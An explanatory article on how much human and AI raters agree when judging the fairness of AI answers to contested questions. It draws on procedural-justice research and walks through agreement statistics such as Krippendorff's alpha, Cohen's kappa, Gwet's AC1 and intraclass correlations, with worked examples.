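# Rater agreement and disagreement in fairness judgements of AI answers

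## What are people asked to judge when they rate an AI answer for fairness?

Rater agreement in AI evaluation is the degree to which raters, usually people but sometimes AI models, give the same answer the same score when they work independently. Raters can check the answer to a factual question against the record. When the question is a contested political or moral one, developers and researchers also want to know whether the answer treats the competing views fairly, and raters often disagree about that.

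A rating form, or rubric, usually splits the judgement of fairness into separate questions, called rubric items. Typical items cover respect for the people who hold each view, neutrality between the views, and fair hearing, meaning how fully the answer states an opposing position and engages with its reasons. Anthropic's even-handedness criteria and the four dimensions of DeliberationBank, a dataset of ratings of AI-written summaries of public opinion, use different categories that overlap with these.

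Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the voting age should fall to 16. An invented reply might run:

> Supporters point out that many 16-year-olds work and pay tax, that they will live longest with today's decisions, and that Austria has let 16-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007. Opponents feel that teenagers are not mature enough. Both sides raise important points, and it is for each country to decide.

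Three raters score the reply from 1 (poor) to 5 (good).

| Rater | Respect | Neutrality | Fair hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports voting at 16 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Opposes voting at 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Undecided | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The supporter sees a polite answer that mentions both sides and makes no recommendation. The opponent notices that supporters "point out" while opponents "feel", and finds no mention of arguments that opponents make, such as that most other adult responsibilities begin at 18, or that parents and teachers could sway a 16-year-old's vote. The undecided rater has no complaint about the tone but agrees with the opponent that one side got only a single bare sentence. So only the opponent thinks the answer isn't neutral, but both the opponent and the undecided rater think it doesn't give each side a fair hearing.

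Some of the spread in scores may come from raters interpreting the numbers differently. An anchor is a written description of what a given score on an item means, such as "2: the answer names the opposing position but does not develop any reason for it". Without anchors, the opponent's 1 and the undecided rater's 2 on fair hearing could stand for the same opinion.

### Procedural justice

These items resemble those used in research on procedural justice, which studies whether people find a process fair apart from whether they like its outcome. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker staged mock disputes under different trial procedures. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) recount that disputants thought a procedure fairer when it let them express their views and argue their case, even when the outcome went against them. Psychologists call that opportunity voice. *Procedure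 and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* reports a later experiment in which researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they faced a charge, though the students knew they were innocent. The students rated an adversary trial, in which opposing advocates present the two sides, as fairer than a nonadversary one, and they also rated its verdict as fairer.

Laboratory trials provide a narrow base for conclusions about fairness. Diamond and Zeisel, in a 1977 *Book Review* of Thibaut and Walker's work, doubted that college students could stand in for the adult public and thought the laboratory version of continental European procedure was at times close to parody. Later surveys of people with real cases partly addressed this objection. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), interviewed 652 Chicago residents who had called the police, been to court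 or been stopped by an officer. The fairness of the process strongly influenced their satisfaction and their views of the authorities.

Tom Tyler, the psychologist who ran that survey, later described four principles of procedural fairness in an article for Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness*. People want voice, meaning a chance to tell their side before anyone decides. They want neutrality, meaning consistent rules and open reasons instead of personal opinion. They want respect, which covers courtesy and attention to their rights, and they want to trust that the authority is sincere. Tyler tested the principles on data from Los Angeles and Oakland, where 239 people in the study had dealt with a court. Their willingness to accept the court's decision was much more strongly related to the fairness of the procedure (a standardised coefficient of 0.68) than to whether the outcome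 favoured them (−0.11). A coefficient of 0 would mean no relation after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

In the same data, voice had the largest total influence on people's overall sense of a fair procedure (0.55), ahead of neutrality (0.49), trust (0.30) and respect (0.28). Its influence was entirely indirect, through the other three. People who felt heard also judged the court more neutral, respectful and trustworthy. They were judging courts, not texts, but if readers of AI answers react similarly, a rater whose side gets one thin sentence will mark the answer down for neutrality and respect as well as for fair hearing, which is the pattern in the opponent's row above.

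The questionnaires come from research on workplaces. Colquitt et al. (2015) distinguish four kinds of fairness: fairness of outcomes, fairness of procedures, interpersonal justice (respect and propriety), and informational justice (truthful and adequate explanation). The last two concern communication. They note that the four dimensions are highly correlated. Three rubric items may therefore provide rather less than three independent pieces of information.

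The organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt published a standard questionnaire on these dimensions in 2001. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) reworded the questionnaire's two communication scales for messages that AI systems send one another. The respect items cover politeness, consideration for others' perspectives and the absence of dismissive remarks. The explanation items cover clarity, honesty and relevant context. All items are rated from 1 to 5. The wording is usable, but the pilot's raters were themselves language models, so the study provides no evidence about how people would respond to it.

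### From a hearing to a text

Unlike a court, which decides something about a person who is present, an AI answer on the voting age decides nothing, and most of the people whose views it describes are absent. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal's six criteria for a fair procedure, which Tyler defines in the 1988 paper, help to identify which aspects of fairness in court also apply to AI answers.

| Leventhal's criterion | In a decision procedure | In one AI answer |
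|---|---|---|
| Representation | Those affected take part in the process | Survives in altered form, as fair hearing |
| Bias suppression | The procedure prevents favouritism | Survives as neutrality in wording and in the choice of reasons |
| Accuracy | The decision is of objectively high quality | Survives: the facts and the positions must be right |
| Ethicality | The process meets general standards of fairness and morality | Survives in part, as respect |
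| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | Invisible without other answers to compare |
| Correctability | There are ways to correct an unfair or mistaken decision | Does not survive: a text has no court of appeal |

Representation changes the most, because people in a courtroom put their case in their own words, whereas in an AI answer a system puts it for them. Voice then depends on how the answer portrays each position, and an answer can fail by leaving a position out or by stating it in a way its holders would disown. It seems to matter little that the answer binds nobody. Thibaut and Walker separated process control, the chance to present one's evidence, from decision control, a say in the final decision. Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983), in *Decision Control and Process Control Effect on Procedural Fairness Judgements*, predicted that disputants would think procedures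 high in process control fairer whether or not the result was binding. Tyler cites work by Lind and colleagues from the same year as finding that process control mattered and decision control did not.

Raters who see only the text of an answer cannot score correctability, because the text gives them no way to pursue a complaint. A user can reply and ask for a better account of the other side, but that is a feature of the chat service. To check consistency, a rater would also need the system's answer to a mirror-image question, such as whether the voting age should rise to 21. Four earlier studies had found consistency to be the main criterion, yet it is missing from the seven issues that independently shaped judgements in Tyler's Chicago survey. This is probably because someone reporting a single encounter has little to compare it with, and a rater with a single answer is in the same position.

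The Chicago list includes whether the authorities were trying to be fair. Readers may form an impression of that motive, but only from the words of the text.

Accuracy is still a usable criterion, but it does not establish neutrality. Every factual statement in the voting-age reply could be true, and the reply would still favour one side through its selection of facts. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, lists ways to mislead with true statements, including omission, cherry-picked examples and slanted framing. He concludes that asking people to rate an answer's "objectivity" produces no useful data, because the word does not specify which facts an answer should include.

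### First-person and third-person items

Stray prefers a question that raters can answer from their own position: does the text "fairly represent your view, among others?" This is a first-person item, because it is about whether the answer treated or represented the rater's own view fairly. That differs from whether the rater wanted the answer, since an opponent of votes at 16 could dislike a reply and still grant that it put the case against them well. A third-person item, such as "Does the answer give the main reasons on each side?", concerns the treatment of views in general, whatever the rater believes.

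If the first two raters in the table are asked Stray's question, the supporter says yes and the opponent says no, and both are right. "Your view" refers to a different position for each rater, so their answers conflict no more than two diners' reports that "my soup was hot" and "my soup was cold". More training would not and should not make their answers match, because each rater has reported accurately on a different position.

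With the third-person item, the two raters are judging the same thing. If they mean the same thing by "main reasons" and only one of them finds the main reasons on each side, at least one has made a mistake. But raters often mean different things by "main reasons". Third-person wording also doesn't keep a rater's own opinions out of the score. Stray points to the hostile media effect, a well-replicated finding that people perceive even careful, balanced news stories as biased when the topic is sufficiently controversial.

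The choice between the two kinds of item also affects what raters will notice. In one of the experiments that Diamond and Zeisel review, Thibaut and Walker tested which of three features of the adversary trial people valued: having two attorneys instead of one, having an attorney aligned with the client rather than the court, and letting the client choose the attorney. Each feature raised satisfaction by the same amount among participants in the dispute, but only having two attorneys made a difference to observers, even though both groups had favoured adversary trials overall in an earlier study. By analogy, detached raters might check that an AI answer presents both sides but overlook whether each side's supporters would have chosen the case made for it. The analogy is loose, since the experiment measured students' satisfaction with a mock trial.

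The wording of a question does not always determine whether a rater is answering a first-person or a third-person item. Binkyte offers the same questions about respect to the parties in an exchange and to outside reviewers. "Was the tone polite?" is close to a first-person item for the person the message addresses and a third-person item for anyone else. A form that doesn't specify whether the rater is a party or an outside reviewer will mix the two kinds of answer.

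### Agreement without accuracy

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same answers agree. Validity is how well a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure, and ratings can be reliable without being valid.

Suppose another reply on the voting age gives each side sixty words, but the opponents' passage says they believe young people should stay out of politics altogether, which few opponents believe. Five raters are asked to score the reply for fair hearing. Pressed for time, they all compare the lengths of the two passages, find them equal and give a 5. The raters agree perfectly, but they have measured length instead of fair hearing. No agreement statistic, including Krippendorff's alpha, could reveal this error, because such statistics are calculated only from the scores.

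If a rater gives the same reply a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Friday without having changed their opinion, at least one of those ratings doesn't reflect the reply's quality. But disagreement between raters on a first-person item doesn't show that the item is unreliable. If the opponent answers no today and again next month, and the supporter answers yes both times, each person's ratings are consistent even though the two never agree.

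### Formats and gold labels

A binary item allows two responses, usually yes and no. An ordinal item has ordered levels, such as scores from 1 to 5, but the steps need not be equal. A rater may see a larger difference between 1 and 2 than between 4 and 5. In a paired comparison, the rater sees two answers and picks the fairer one.

The rating format affects how much disagreement appears. If the scores in the table were converted to yes or no, with 3 or more counting as yes, all three raters would agree on respect, which would hide the opponent's reservation about "feel". On fair hearing, the opponent and the undecided rater, who were a point apart, would have the same score.

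Raters who disagree on scores may still agree in a paired comparison. If a second version of the reply added the opponents' missing arguments, all three raters might choose it over the original while still differing on what score either deserves. However, the version they choose may also be unfair. Developers already collect paired judgements on a large scale. Stray notes that a common method of training chatbots relies on a model that predicts which of two outputs a human rater would prefer. A rater can prefer an answer without finding it fair, so those judgements cannot simply be used as fairness ratings.

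Many projects then reduce the ratings to a gold label, the single label they treat as correct, usually by majority vote or a senior rater's ruling. In the binary version of the table, the majority label is yes for neutrality, so the opponent is counted as wrong, and no for fair hearing, so the supporter is counted as wrong. This procedure doesn't make sense for a first-person item such as "Was your view fairly represented?", because the majority answer may show little more than which side had more raters on the panel.

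The gap between the supporter's 4 and the opponent's 2 on neutrality may be a measurement problem. The item may have been vague, the scale may have lacked anchors, or one rater may have scored the reply on political opinion rather than on its text. If so, better instructions should narrow the gap, and averaging over more raters should cancel much of what remains. Alternatively, the gap may reflect how the reply treats different people. A rater who holds the neglected view may have noticed a slant in the verbs that the others missed, and any method that lets the majority override that rater's score would discard the only record of the slant.

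## How is agreement between raters measured?

Two raters who score an answer without reading it will still sometimes give it the same score. Most agreement statistics therefore compare the raters' actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The input is a grid of scores with a row for each rater and a column for each answer. Each rubric item needs its own calculation, because raters may agree closely on respect and hardly at all on fair hearing.

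### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the share of answers that two raters score identically. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into two categories. Suppose the items are AI answers and the observers judge whether each one is respectful. Meg says yes to two answers and Owen says yes to four. They agree on six of the ten, so their percent agreement is 60%.

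If Meg and Owen had both answered without reading, with Meg saying yes at random 20% of the time and Owen 40%, both would have said yes to 8% of answers (0.2 × 0.4) and no to 48% (0.8 × 0.6). They would have agreed 56% of the time, only slightly less than their actual 60%.

The chance level also depends on the rating format. Two people who choose at random, with every option equally likely, will match half the time on a yes-or-no item and a fifth of the time on a five-point scale, so 60% agreement is much further above chance on the five-point scale. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that 0% is not a sensible bottom for a measure of agreement, because raters who worked independently would almost never disagree about every answer.

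In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and negative values mean less. For Meg and Owen, kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.09.

Cohen's kappa handles two raters. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles more, and it calculates chance agreement from the pooled ratings instead of each rater's own rates. 30% of Meg and Owen's combined ratings are yes, so pooled chance agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and kappa falls to 0.05. The two kappas differ only because Owen says yes twice as often as Meg, which is itself a disagreement, yet it raises Cohen's kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious defect. They were arguing for Krippendorff's own statistic at the time, but the arithmetic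 supports their criticism.

The basic forms of Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa do not suit a five-point fairness item very well. Both treat ratings of 4 and 5 as the same level of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, although weighted versions of Cohen's kappa count close ratings as partial agreement. Fleiss' kappa also normally needs the same number of ratings for every answer. Both can be low when nearly all ratings fall in one category, a problem that Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient, was designed to solve.

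### Krippendorff's alpha, step by step

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same answer. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled at random among the answers. Alpha is 1 when raters never differ and 0 when they differ as much as shuffled ratings would.

Suppose three raters score four answers from 1 to 5 for respect, but one rater skips the third answer. The first step is to compare every pair of ratings given to the same answer. A distance function determines how much each difference counts. Here it squares the difference, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a two-point gap counts as 4.

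| Answer | Ratings | Squared differences between pairs | Mean | Mean × number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 5, 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Second | 2, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Third | 4, 4, missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 2 |

The last column weights each answer by its number of ratings. It adds up to 6, and there are 11 ratings, so observed disagreement is 6/11, or 0.545.

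The missing rating needs no special treatment. The third answer has one pair of ratings instead of three and a weight of 2 instead of 3. If only one rater had scored it, there would be no pair to compare, and Krippendorff's method would exclude that rating from the whole calculation.

To calculate expected disagreement, we pool all 11 ratings, ignoring which answer they belong to. The pool holds two 1s, three 2s, one 3, three 4s and two 5s, which make 55 possible pairs.

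| Gap between the two ratings | Number of pairs | Squared gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 108 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The totals add up to 242, and dividing by 55 gives an expected disagreement of 4.4. Alpha is 1 − 0.545/4.4, or 0.88. The raters' disagreement is about an eighth of what we would expect if the ratings were shuffled.

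Percent agreement on the same data is only 40%, because four of the ten within-answer pairs match exactly. But the raters never differed by more than a point on an answer, and they clearly separated the answers they thought respectful from those they didn't.

Squaring the differences between ratings makes alpha sensitive to a single extreme score. If the first answer's ratings change from 5, 5 and 4 to 5, 5 and 1, alpha drops from 0.88 to 0.32. Alpha is the same whether the rater who gave the 1 pressed the wrong key or belongs to a group that the answer insults.

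### Choosing the distance

If we treat the five scores as unordered categories, like colours, any two different scores are a distance of 1 apart. Observed disagreement stays at 0.545, because every mismatch within an answer was a one-point gap, which already counted as 1. But expected disagreement falls from 4.4 to 0.855, because 47 of the 55 pooled pairs are mismatches. Alpha is now 1 − 0.545/0.855, or 0.36.

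The ratings and the observed disagreement are the same, but the raters no longer get credit for avoiding large gaps. Shuffled ratings would often put a 1 beside a 4 or a 5, which these raters never did. The squared distance counts this in their favour, whereas the unordered version treats a 1 beside a 5 as no worse than a 4 beside a 5.

Squaring the difference between two scores treats the steps on the scale as equal. For ordinal items, where they may not be, Krippendorff defines a distance that uses only the order of the scores and how often raters used each one. This distance is the number of ratings between the two scores plus half the ratings at each of them, all squared. From 4 to 5 in the example, the sum is half of the three 4s plus half of the two 5s, or 2.5, which squares to 6.25. From 2 to 4, it is half of the three 2s, the single 3 and half of the three 4s, or 4, which squares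 to 16. With these distances, observed disagreement is 3, expected disagreement is 21 and alpha is 0.86.

Multiplying all the distances between ratings by the same number does not change alpha, because observed and expected disagreement change by the same factor. For example, alpha stays the same when 1-to-5 ratings are converted linearly to a 0-to-100 scale.

The choice of distance also affects results on real data. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles on whether their tone suggested that a political challenger was a sure loser (0) or a likely winner (3). Ordinal alpha was 0.76, but it fell to 0.48 when the categories were treated as unordered. Most disagreements were a single step apart. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when three raters scored a university chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. On correctness, ordinal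 alpha was 0.69 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. Raters were often split between 1 and 2, and Fleiss' kappa treats a one-point difference the same as a two-point difference.

Researchers should choose the distance based on what the scale means, and do so before they see the results, so that they can't just report whichever alpha is highest. An ordinal distance is the safer default for a five-point fairness item. An unordered distance suits items whose options are only names, such as "Which side does this answer favour?"

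### The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80

Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's 2004 textbook as saying that it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit where tentative conclusions are acceptable. Both cut-offs are used to decide whether researchers can rely on the ratings in later analysis. This test is stricter than checking whether raters agree more than chance would predict, since data can be far better than random and still too noisy to use. Hayes and Krippendorff call the comparison with chance irrelevant.

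The argument for 0.8 began with an observation Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. When reliability was below 0.8, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to reach statistical significance. This pattern depended on how many texts researchers usually coded and how strong the correlations were, so there is no reason to expect 0.8 to be right for every use of fairness ratings.

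Nothing changes abruptly at an alpha of 0.8 or 0.667. Observed disagreement is a fifth of expected disagreement at 0.8 and a third at 0.667. If raters use all five points of a scale equally often, the expected squared difference between two ratings is 4. Two raters then typically differ by about 0.9 points at an alpha of 0.8 and by about 1.15 points at 0.667 (the square roots of 0.8 and 1.33). That gap seems too small to explain why data should be trustworthy at 0.8 but only barely usable at 0.667.

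The reliability needed depends on the decision. If a developer compares two chatbots by their average respect score over 500 answers, much of the random error in individual ratings will cancel out, and an alpha of 0.6 may be enough. If the developer wants to flag particular answers as disrespectful, 0.8 may be too low. Whether the newspaper ratings above meet the 0.667 cut-off also depends on the distance function.

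Other conventions describe levels of agreement in words. Farinas and colleagues call agreement on correctness "substantial / moderate" and treat the raters' consensus as a stable reference for judging an AI grader. Their alpha of 0.69 would support only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

Some studies use alpha as a filter before further analysis. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) sorted 46 language models into tiers by their alpha against human-set labels, then examined the kinds of error that models in the reliable tier made.

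A cut-off for agreement is meaningless if the raters did not work independently. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, requires raters to follow the same written instructions and not to discuss the task with one another. Settling doubtful cases by consensus raises alpha, but the higher figure is no longer evidence of how new raters would apply the same instructions. He also asks for enough raters to reflect the diversity of the people who will use the data, and warns that two may be too few. For contested political questions, that probably means including raters from each side.

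### A bootstrap interval for alpha

An alpha calculated from four answers could easily have been different with four others. A bootstrap estimates how much alpha might vary by drawing new samples from the data already collected.

1. Draw four answers at random from the four in the data, allowing repeats, and keep all the ratings of each one.
2. Calculate alpha for this new sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
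4. Sort the alphas and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

Four answers give only 256 equally likely draws, few enough to work through them all. The interval runs from 0.00 to 0.91. One draw, the third answer four times, has to be left out because all its ratings are 4s and alpha would be zero divided by zero. Draws such as the first answer three times and the third answer once are at the low end. Their ratings are all 4s and 5s, so one-point disagreements are as large as chance would produce, and alpha is exactly 0.

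So the 0.88 in the worked example is almost no evidence of how much these raters would agree on other answers. The example shows how to calculate alpha, but it is too small to be a model for a real study.

The interval depends on what the bootstrap resamples. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha*, draws pairs of ratings instead of whole answers, and holds expected disagreement fixed because it is usually more stable. He suggests 20,000 samples. His procedure does not apply when alpha is exactly 1 or when the ratings do not vary. On the four answers, it would give an interval that is far too narrow. No pair differs by more than a point, so even if every pair in a sample disagreed, observed disagreement would be 1 and alpha would be 1 − 1/4.4, or 0.77. The interval could never go below that, however unusual the four answers were.

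With more data, a bootstrap can estimate how likely alpha is to fall below a cut-off, which a single alpha value does not show. For the newspaper ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff drew 10,000 samples of pairs and got an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around the ordinal alpha of 0.76. Alpha was below 0.80 in 94.7% of the samples and below 0.70 in only about 1%. A researcher who needed 0.80 should not use those ratings, but one who would accept 0.70 could be fairly confident in them.

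*Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) recommends replacing the usual bootstrap with a jackknife, which measures how much alpha changes as different parts of the data are left out in turn, and reports that this gives much better confidence intervals. According to *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, testing for a minimum alpha of 0.800 at the 5% level takes at least 139 coded passages when there are two raters and four equally common categories.

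All these methods keep the same raters, so an interval from resampled answers indicates how much this panel might agree on other answers, not how much another panel might agree. If three raters all support letting 16-year-olds vote, resampling the answers can't show how an opponent would have scored them.

### One rater or a panel

Researchers who score fairness on a numerical scale often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from raters differing over the same answer. Hayes and Krippendorff note that with two raters and squared distances, alpha equals an early version of the ICC.

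Three answers in the example have scores from all three raters. The variance of ratings within an answer is 0.333. The three answers' average scores have a variance of 2.926, but part of that comes from rater disagreement. Because each average combines three ratings, that part is a third of 0.333, or 0.111. Subtracting it leaves 2.815 as the variance between the answers themselves. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for one rater is 2.815 / (2.815 + 0.333), or 0.89.

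If the developer plans to use the average of the three scores, the relevant ICC is higher. Averaging reduces the disagreement to 0.111, which gives an ICC of 2.815 / (2.815 + 0.111), or 0.96. The 0.89 calculated from the same ratings indicates how far to trust a single rater's score.

Some versions of the ICC measure consistency, which ignores differences in strictness. Suppose one rater gives four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. They rank the answers identically and are always a point apart. A consistency ICC is 1, but alpha with squared distances is only 0.71. Consistency is enough for comparing answers when the same raters score all of them. It is not enough when different raters score different answers, since an answer can then do badly just because it went to the strict rater. (Cronbach's alpha, which shares a Greek letter with Krippendorff's, is also a measure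 of consistency and would also be 1 here.)

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had four trained human evaluators rate 60 one-sentence AI interpretations of interviews with teachers, with three evaluators scoring each one. The single-rater ICC was between 0.49 and 0.55 across the three items (accuracy, nuance and coherence), and the ICC for the average of three raters was between 0.74 and 0.78. None of the items measured fairness, so these results are not evidence about fairness judgements. The figures may also be somewhat high, because the team used a consistency ICC even though the evaluators rotated. Differences in the evaluators' strictness could therefore affect the average scores without lowering the ICC.

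### The Spearman-Brown formula

The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the reliability of a panel's average from the reliability of one rater. If *r* is the single-rater reliability and *k* the number of raters, then

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Suppose *r* is 0.5. For a panel of 3, the formula gives 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. For a panel of 10, it gives 5 / 5.5, or 0.91.

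A reliability of 0.5 means that differences between answers and disagreement between raters contribute equal variance, say 1 each. If the raters' deviations are independent, averaging three raters cuts the variance from disagreement to 1/3, so reliability, the share of variance due to the answers, rises to 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. With ten raters it is 1 / (1 + 1/10), or 0.91. The first two extra raters add 0.25 to reliability, while the next seven add only 0.16. Han and colleagues report figures that fit the formula, with a reliability of 0.492 for one rater and 0.744 for three.

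A developer can also calculate how many raters a panel needs to reach a target reliability. If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, the panel needs four raters to reach 0.8 and nine to reach 0.9. If a single rater's reliability is only 0.2, it needs 16 to reach 0.8.

If single-rater reliability is above zero, the average rating of a large enough panel will have high reliability. Fifty raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.1 barely agree, but their average rating has a reliability of 0.85. Readers therefore cannot tell from a reported reliability of 0.85 whether raters agreed about fairness unless they also know the panel size or the single-rater figure.

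### What averaging assumes

Averaging treats each rater's deviation from the mean as error. That is reasonable if all the raters are trying to judge the same quality and sometimes misread the answer or lose concentration, because these lapses are independent and cancel out.

Suppose ten raters judge whether an answer on the voting age is respectful. Five supporters of votes at 16 give it a 5, and five opponents give it a 1. The average is 3, a score no rater gave. A second panel with the same political balance might well average 3 again, so the result would be repeatable, but a panel of eight supporters and two opponents would average 4.2. The score would depend on whom the developer recruited, and adding more raters in the same proportions would not change that.

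The Spearman-Brown formula can also be badly wrong when raters' deviations are correlated. Suppose the single-rater reliability is 0.5 and half of the disagreement comes from two political camps of equal size. On any given answer, everyone in a camp leans the same way, and the two camps lean in opposite directions. If a developer recruits ten raters from only one camp, their shared lean raises their single-rater ICC to 0.75, and the formula gives their average a reliability of 0.97. But the shared lean does not cancel in the average, so that average shares only about 65% of its variance with the average for the whole population. The developer could not detect this from the ten raters' scores, because none of them come from the other camp.

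## Why can raters who nearly always agree get a low alpha?

Alpha depends on both the raters and which answers they score. Suppose two raters decide whether each of ten AI answers gives the opposing view a fair hearing, and they agree on eight. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 4 | 8 |
| Both say no | 4 | 0 |
| Split | 2 | 2 |
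| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |

The first set's 20 ratings contain ten yeses and ten noes, so 100 of the 190 possible pairs are mismatches and expected disagreement is 0.526. The second set has 18 yeses and two noes, so only 36 pairs are mismatches and expected disagreement is 0.189. Observed disagreement is 0.2 in both sets, which is well below the disagreement expected from shuffled ratings in the first set but slightly above it in the second.

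If the two noes were placed at random among the 20 ratings, they would fall on different answers 18 times in 19. The raters would then disagree on 1.89 of the ten answers on average, slightly fewer than the 2 they actually disagreed on, so alpha is slightly negative (−0.06). With 18 yeses and two noes, the only other possible alpha is 1, which occurs when both noes fall on the same answer.

Adding one answer that both raters reject would raise alpha from −0.06 to 0.42. A bootstrap interval doesn't reflect this sensitivity, because the raters never both said no and so no resample can contain such an answer. The 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0, which could be mistaken for firm evidence that the raters are unreliable.

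### The prevalence effect

Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, because it depends on how common each category is, or the kappa paradox, because Cohen's kappa behaves in much the same way. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described two paradoxes. In the first, shown in the table, an uneven spread of labels lowers the coefficient despite high agreement. In the second, seen with Meg and Owen, the raters' differing rates of yes raise kappa. In the second set, kappa is −0.11 if each rater gives one no, but 0 if one rater gives both noes. Alpha pools the ratings, so it is −0.06 either way.

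Whether the first paradox is a defect depends on what the statistic is for. Krippendorff describes alpha as a measure of agreement among people "drawing distinctions" among the things they rate. When nearly all the ratings are the same, they contain little evidence about whether the raters can tell a fair answer from an unfair one, so a low alpha doesn't prove that they can't. Krippendorff's 2011 paper *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* proposes two measures to accompany alpha. They show how much information a set of ratings carries about reliability, and are similar to the power of a statistical test.

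A question about whether answers are respectful is likely to run into this problem if the chatbot is nearly always polite. Two raters might say yes to 99% of its answers because the answers are respectful, or because neither rater is reading closely. When almost all the answers are polite, the ratings give little evidence of which explanation is right.

The effect appears in AI models' ratings of real AI answers. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six language models judged whether a chatbot had refused a request. The chatbot often refused English requests about violence and other overt harms, and the judges had 95.5% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.90 on these. It almost never refused requests about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, where raw agreement rose to 99.8%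 but alpha fell to 0.40.

A low alpha can also come from a real dispute. The same judges had 74% raw agreement and an alpha of −0.04 on whether the responses in the second group were safe. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of the responses unsafe, saying that a language model should not give such advice at all. More examples of unsafe responses would not settle whether a model should give such advice.

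### Gwet's AC1

In Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, the statistician Kilem Gwet traces the paradox to the way kappa and related coefficients estimate chance agreement. He starts from the premise that raters guess only some of the time, when they don't know where a case belongs. For two raters and a yes-or-no item, his coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

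chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the share of yeses among all the ratings.

The chance term is the probability that at least one rater guesses, multiplied by the probability that the raters then match, which is one half when there are two options. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates the first probability by 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when yeses and noes are equally common and close to 0 when nearly all the ratings are the same. The chance term is therefore 2π(1 − π).

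In the first set, π is 0.5 and chance agreement is 0.5, so AC1 is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.60. In the second, π is 0.9 and chance agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.8 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.76. The second set therefore scores higher than the first on AC1, but much lower on alpha.

An example with two equally skilled raters illustrates Gwet's case for AC1. Suppose each correctly judges 90% of fair answers and 90% of unfair ones, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), however many of the answers are fair. But by Gwet's equations, kappa falls from 0.64 when half the answers are fair to 0.25 when 95% are, although the raters' skill is the same. AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76 over the same range. These raters would score 0.78 on Gwet's definition of true reliability, which sets aside every agreement involving a guess. AC1 is close to that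 score when 95% of the answers are fair, but no closer than kappa when half are.

Like Gwet, Xie (2013) argues for AC1 over Cohen's kappa, using yes-or-no ratings from two raters. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, add that chance agreement should rise with task difficulty, since people guess more when they are unsure. Feng's earlier work found that AC1's chance term rises with difficulty, whereas alpha's falls. If most answers are plainly respectful, alpha's chance term is high even though the raters have little need to guess.

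### Can AC1 flatter the raters?

Gwet illustrates the paradox with two raters who sort 125 cases into plus and minus. Both rate 118 of the cases plus. One rater gives two minuses and the other gives five, but never to the same case. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Scott's pi is an older coefficient that pools the ratings as alpha does. Gwet thinks we should expect high reliability from these raters, and AC1 is 0.94.

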